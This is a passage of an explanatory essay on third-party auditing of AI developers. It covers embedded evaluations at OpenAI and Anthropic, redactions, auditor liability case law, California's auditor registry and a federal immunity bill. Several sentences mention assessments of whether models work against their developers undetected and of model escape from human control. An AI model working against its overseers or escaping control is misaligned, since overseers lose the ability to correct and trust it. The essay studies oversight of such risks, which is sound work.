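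Apollo Research has more time, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

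Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive result would still be useful if Apollo reported it clearly. Apollo's terms require OpenAI to let Apollo describe the limits on its work, so readers should be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look.

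Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer says that a safety monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it gives management some control over evidence that may reflect badly on management.

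The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models could matter more. Transluce will test at least one such model. If that model is much more deceptive than those OpenAI has released, the public report will still cover only the released ones. Transluce controls the text, so OpenAI has no general veto, but it has something close to a veto over findings about internal models. Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks arise while companies use models internally, long before release.

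OpenAI can also request publication delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a security flaw before attackers learn of it, but a long one could make the report useless because the company may have replaced the model by then. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed a week after finishing the work.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

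Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence in that assessment but nothing in the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though it could have vetoed that review. This is probably because the later team had seen much more that a competitor would want. So better access can lead to a more heavily redacted report, even under better publication terms.

The case for secrecy is strongest for information that would help someone cause harm, such as a working method for getting past a weapons filter. This secrecy can often be temporary, because once the developer has repaired a flaw, it usually has much less reason to hide that the flaw existed or how long the repair took.

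Anthropic says it made its redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. That may be a real safety concern, since its chief executive has called for slower development. But a company also has a commercial interest in keeping such information from its rivals, and outsiders can't tell from a redaction which motive mattered more. The same information can also be the best evidence of risk, because assessing how quickly a company's models are improving requires data about how the company improves them.

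In November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter on December 4, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The letter included no offer to let members read the material in confidence, which would have addressed at least part of the concern about competitors.

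Verification matters here because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it must rely on judgments that nobody else can examine, particularly while it has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

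Assessors have won some protection against the misuse of secrecy. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Mowshowitz quotes a similar term in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which also bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. These rights let readers discount a conclusion when they can't see the evidence for it. But these disclosures can't fully replace the evidence, and METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

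A better safeguard is to give the complete report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions. That committee can pressure executives, but it is part of the foundation's own board. Brundage and colleagues would also give regulators the full report in some cases, whereas Illinois's law gives officials only a redacted copy. A regulator with the full text could check whether each redaction protected a real secret.

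Redactions can also shift blame. A developer facing a lawsuit could quote an assessor's favorable conclusion, while the injured person would need a court order to see the evidence behind it. A fair rule would bar a developer from relying on a conclusion in court unless it also gives the other side the evidence, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

### Whose risks the assessors examine

Even an auditor with full access can focus on the wrong danger. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, says a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT gives New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much of what employers do.

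The embedded assessments meet the first condition reasonably well, at least for one kind of risk. They cover training and internal use, where the attack on Hugging Face began, as well as the finished product. They meet the second condition less well. OpenAI's first four assessments focus on whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, and none is mainly about bad medical advice, discrimination or harm to children.

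That focus is defensible for a small pilot because few outsiders can study these risks without inside access, while anyone can ask a chatbot about drug doses. It becomes a problem if OpenAI presents the assessments as evidence that its products are safe in general. Whether the assessments meet CDT's third condition then depends on how precisely the published reports describe their scope. A patient who sues over a dangerous dose should be able to show from the report itself that the assessors never tested the chatbot's medical advice.

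## Who holds the auditors to account?

An auditor that carelessly passes a dangerous AI system faces little legal risk today. Outsiders often can't sue over a careless audit, and contracts limit what clients can recover. The main federal bill would make some auditors almost immune. In accounting, a public body inspects the auditors' work, and some evidence suggests that these inspections improve audits. California will soon register AI auditors, but its law doesn't provide for routine inspections.

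### Why outsiders often can't sue

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth just over $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. An employee had entered about $707,000 of invented sales in the books, and the 17 invoices for those sales lacked shipping numbers. Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing the certificate. When Stern went bankrupt, Ultramares sued Touche, and a jury awarded Ultramares about $188,000.

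Cardozo (1931) wrote for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* that the jury could reasonably find the audit careless, but that Touche owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. The firm had given Stern 32 copies of the certificate without knowing who would see them. Cardozo reasoned that if every reader could sue, one mistake might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

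After the ruling, outsiders could still sue an auditor for fraud, which includes claiming to know something one doesn't. They could also sue for carelessness if the auditor had done the work mainly for their benefit. Cardozo gave the example of a bean seller who hired weighers to certify a shipment's weight for a particular buyer. Many states have since let small groups sue for carelessness if the auditor knew they would rely on the report, but few let every reader do so.

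The rule matters most for financial losses. A hospital that wasted money on a badly audited chatbot might have no claim against the auditor, while a patient injured by the chatbot would have a better chance. American courts are more willing to let people sue over careless inspections that lead to physical harm. In 1969, for example, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

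The patient would still have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented her injury. Suppose a careful auditor had a 70 percent chance of finding the fault, and the developer then had a 70 percent chance of fixing it. The audit would have had a 49 percent chance of preventing her injury, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply.

The developer can sue the auditor it hired, but auditors' contracts often limit damages, sometimes to the fee. If a $300,000 audit missed a fault that cost the developer $50 million, a limit equal to the fee would leave the auditor paying 0.6 percent of the loss. A contract may also require the developer to pay the auditor's costs if someone else sues the auditor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't consider an accountant independent if a client has promised to cover the accountant's liability for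 its own negligence.

### The audit of Jensen Farms

On July 25, 2011, an auditor visited the melon-packing plant of Jensen Farms in Colorado and rated it "superior", with a score of 96 percent. He worked for Bio Food Safety, an agent of the auditing company Primus Labs, according to Marler's *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*. People started falling ill within days. The farm's cantaloupes carried the bacterium listeria, which infected 146 people in 28 states and killed 30, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*. Later counts put the deaths slightly higher.

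In September, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the plant's design let water pool near equipment and walkways. Marler notes in *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* that the July audit had given the floors 10 out of 10 on a question about standing water. The plant may have been drier in July, but its design was probably the same.

The audit missed some faults and also tested the wrong things. The auditor graded the plant against basic industry standards instead of the FDA's safety guidance, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). Retailers often relied on such audits to decide whether food was safe, but an auditing company's representative told congressional investigators that audits weren't meant to help clients improve their safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely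 Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012).

The farm had also bought used equipment, partly on the private auditor's advice, and the FDA later considered that equipment a probable factor in the outbreak. An auditor who gives such advice may later have to judge its results.

Primus passed 98.7 percent of the operations it reviewed in 2010, according to Penn State Food Safety (2012), so a retailer could learn very little from a pass. The high rate doesn't prove that Primus was lenient, because farms may prepare well for audits.

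The farm went bankrupt in 2012 despite its high rating. Its owners pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and received probation. Victims also sued Primus, and most of those cases ended in confidential settlements. Primus may have paid a substantial amount, but other auditors couldn't learn from the settlements how much a careless audit might cost them.

### The breast-implant cases

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that wasn't approved for medical use. To sell implants in the EU, it needed a private certifier to approve its quality system, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

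French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. PIP went bankrupt, and a court sentenced its founder to four years in prison in 2013. Patients sought compensation from TÜV, which could still pay them but argued that PIP had deceived it too.

| Year | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court in Toulon | Liable to patients |
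| 2015 | Appeal court in Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records, but a duty to act on evidence of a problem |
| 2017 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient |
| 2020 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in another case | Certifiers can in principle be liable to patients |
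| 2021 | Appeal court in Paris | Negligent |

The EU court let each country decide when a careless certifier must pay patients, which is one reason the results differed. The court also required auditors to look more closely when they find warning signs, but an auditor who never opens the purchasing records is unlikely to find any.

The threat of lawsuits can't have deterred TÜV much before 2010, because nobody knew whether patients could sue. The later rulings may have made other certifiers more careful, but European lawmakers acted before that was clear. Rules they adopted in 2017 require certifiers to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of such devices at least once every five years.

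### Inspecting the accountants

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. That left large companies with four big accounting firms to choose from instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

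Accounting firms that audited US public companies used to review one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favorable review around the time Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors examine the files of selected audits to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. They can also criticize a firm's internal quality controls, but that criticism stays private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

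Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms in their countries, even firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In his 2016 paper *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared those firms with auditors the PCAOB could inspect.

In Lamoreaux's study, auditors open to inspection were more likely than other auditors to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, so it's harder to argue that these auditors had always been better.

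Countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways that changed over the same years. Auditors may also have issued the extra warnings to protect themselves, though that wouldn't easily explain why their clients seemed to manipulate profits less. The study is fairly good evidence that auditors work harder when a public inspector might review their files.

Inspection can also remove bad auditors from the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 reforms. Those who left had tended to do worse work than those who stayed. The auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive.

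Public inspection hasn't made accounting audits reliable. In 2023 the PCAOB's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits they inspected. That figure overstates the usual rate, because inspectors tend to choose riskier audits. KPMG staff also obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

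An inspector of AI auditors could do similar work without testing every model again. If an auditor reported that it had checked a safety filter on 20 versions of a chatbot, the inspector could ask for the records of all 20 checks and see what the auditor did about any that failed. Surprise retests, like the backchecks in Gujarat, would catch invented results that looked convincing on paper. But statistical comparisons like Lamoreaux's need many audits, and there are few of frontier developers, so it would be hard to measure whether inspection improved those audits.

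### California's registry

California's AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help make a weapon may therefore fall outside the law.

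To register, an auditor pays a fee and tells the Government Operations Agency about its services, certifications and methods. Registration doesn't test competence, and the public registry must include a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

The conduct rules are more demanding. Auditors can't assess systems they helped design or operate, and nobody working on an audit can seek a job with the audited company. Auditors also can't assign someone to audit work that person was materially responsible for as the company's employee within the previous 12 months. They must describe in their reports any important evidence or access they lacked, and keep supporting documents for 10 years.

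The law doesn't stop an auditor from taking a job with the company the day after finishing its audit. A 2025 version would have prohibited this for 12 months, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law also doesn't prohibit contracts that limit the damages an auditor may owe, and it gives injured people no new right to sue.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can then investigate. It can remove an offender from the registry after giving them a chance to fix the problem or object, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would be a serious penalty for a firm that depends on covered audits. If the auditor is an accountant, the agency instead notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its usual procedures.

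The agency depends on complaints, as New York City did with its hiring law, and it may receive few. A developer that benefits from a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and the public may never see the report, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it only to the developer. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees. AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report violations, which should help, but employees may still be reluctant to accuse their own firm.

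The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. It warned that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and distrust. The final law only partly addresses this objection. It requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" and lets the agency adopt further rules on auditors' competence and conduct.

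### Who would write the standards?

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), David Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent body to develop and update audit methods. They argue that simply publishing more standards could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and developers would ignore them. A board could revise its rules as AI changes, and would cover the whole development process as well as the finished product. They compare the board to the institutions that maintain standards in accounting, aviation and nuclear power.

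A board would also make auditors easier to hold responsible. Courts and inspectors can't readily decide whether an auditor was careless if nobody has agreed what a careful one would do. But official standards can protect bad audits too. The forensic laboratories' audits complied with a standard that required very little testing. A board that depended on developers or large accounting firms for its experts might write similarly undemanding rules, which auditors could then cite as proof of care.

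### Immunity for federal verifiers

The draft Great American AI Act would give immunity to IVOs, private auditors licensed by the government. The summary of the draft from Rep. Trahan's office lists no exception to that immunity. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July 2026, spells out the immunity and adds a narrow exception. The bill went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

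The immunity in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers claims that arise when a catastrophic risk becomes real. An injured person could sue a licensed IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing proof, a higher standard than usual. She couldn't demand the IVO's documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss her case. If the IVO had met its legal obligations, it would win automatically.

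If an IVO knowingly approved inadequate safeguards and a model then helped criminals destroy $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the property's owners would have no claim against the IVO. The immunity wouldn't block a claim by a patient injured by one bad dose from a chatbot, because an injury to one person isn't a catastrophe under the bill. She would still face the usual difficulties of suing an auditor.

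The government would still have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified didn't control catastrophic risk well enough, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives auditors a strong reason to report faults. Officials could also read the full reports and order new assessments to check earlier findings, much like a backcheck. They would have to use these powers to catch a false pass before an accident. Revoking a license might also be difficult if only two or three IVOs existed.

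Daniel King, a supporter of the bill, expects reputation and the threat of losing a license to keep IVOs rigorous. He argues that developers would avoid IVOs that charged more or were known to be slow or incompetent. But a careful audit may well be slower and more expensive, so this competition could favor superficial work.

### Would the threat of lawsuits make AI auditors more careful?

The case for liability is that an auditor who might have to pay for a false pass has a reason to look harder and resist pressure from clients. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors under Illinois's law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He argues that, with little public oversight, only the uncertain prospect of lawsuits would discourage developers from hiring auditors who approve everything.

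Liability has a limited effect on a small organization. An auditor with $10 million in assets could pay 1 percent of the damage from a $1 billion accident, and it would have the same $10 million at stake if the damage were $50 billion. Immunity would therefore take little compensation from the victims of a catastrophe, but it would remove the auditor's fear of losing everything.

Insurance could increase what victims recover. Federal rules already require independent auditors of renewable fuel credits to carry professional liability insurance and disclose how much coverage they have, according to FindLaw. But an insurer might refuse to cover an AI evaluator, or charge more than a small nonprofit can afford. Even an evaluator that did nothing wrong could spend millions of dollars defending itself.

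Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that the developer's insurer do the verification. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. An AI insurer would similarly have to pay if it underestimated a danger. Weil accepts that this wouldn't work by itself for catastrophes too large for the insurer to cover. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

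The main objection to liability is that it could drive away capable auditors. The small accounting firms that left after 2002 were generally the weaker ones, but in AI, small organizations such as METR and Apollo Research have done some of the most useful testing. If they stopped and only large accounting firms could take the risk, audits might become less technical. It isn't clear how likely this is, since no AI evaluator is known to have closed because of a lawsuit.

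Auditors who stayed in the market could protect themselves by drawing fewer conclusions. Something like this may already have happened in Europe, where large accounting firms gave no opinion on many of the platform duties that regulators were investigating. The firms had other reasons for caution, and it is only suspected that fear of liability influenced them. But an AI developer would learn little about what to fix from a report full of disclaimers.

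One compromise, based on the fraud rule in *Ultramares*, would make an auditor liable for claiming to have done work it hadn't done, or for recklessly ignoring clear signs of danger, but not for an honest mistake in a difficult judgment. If an auditor wrote that it had tested a filter on 20 versions of a chatbot but had tested only three, an injured patient could sue. Had it correctly written "three", a fault in a fourth version would not by itself give her grounds to sue. This would punish some of the worst false passes without making small evaluators pay for every fault they missed, and auditors could reduce their risk by describing their work accurately.
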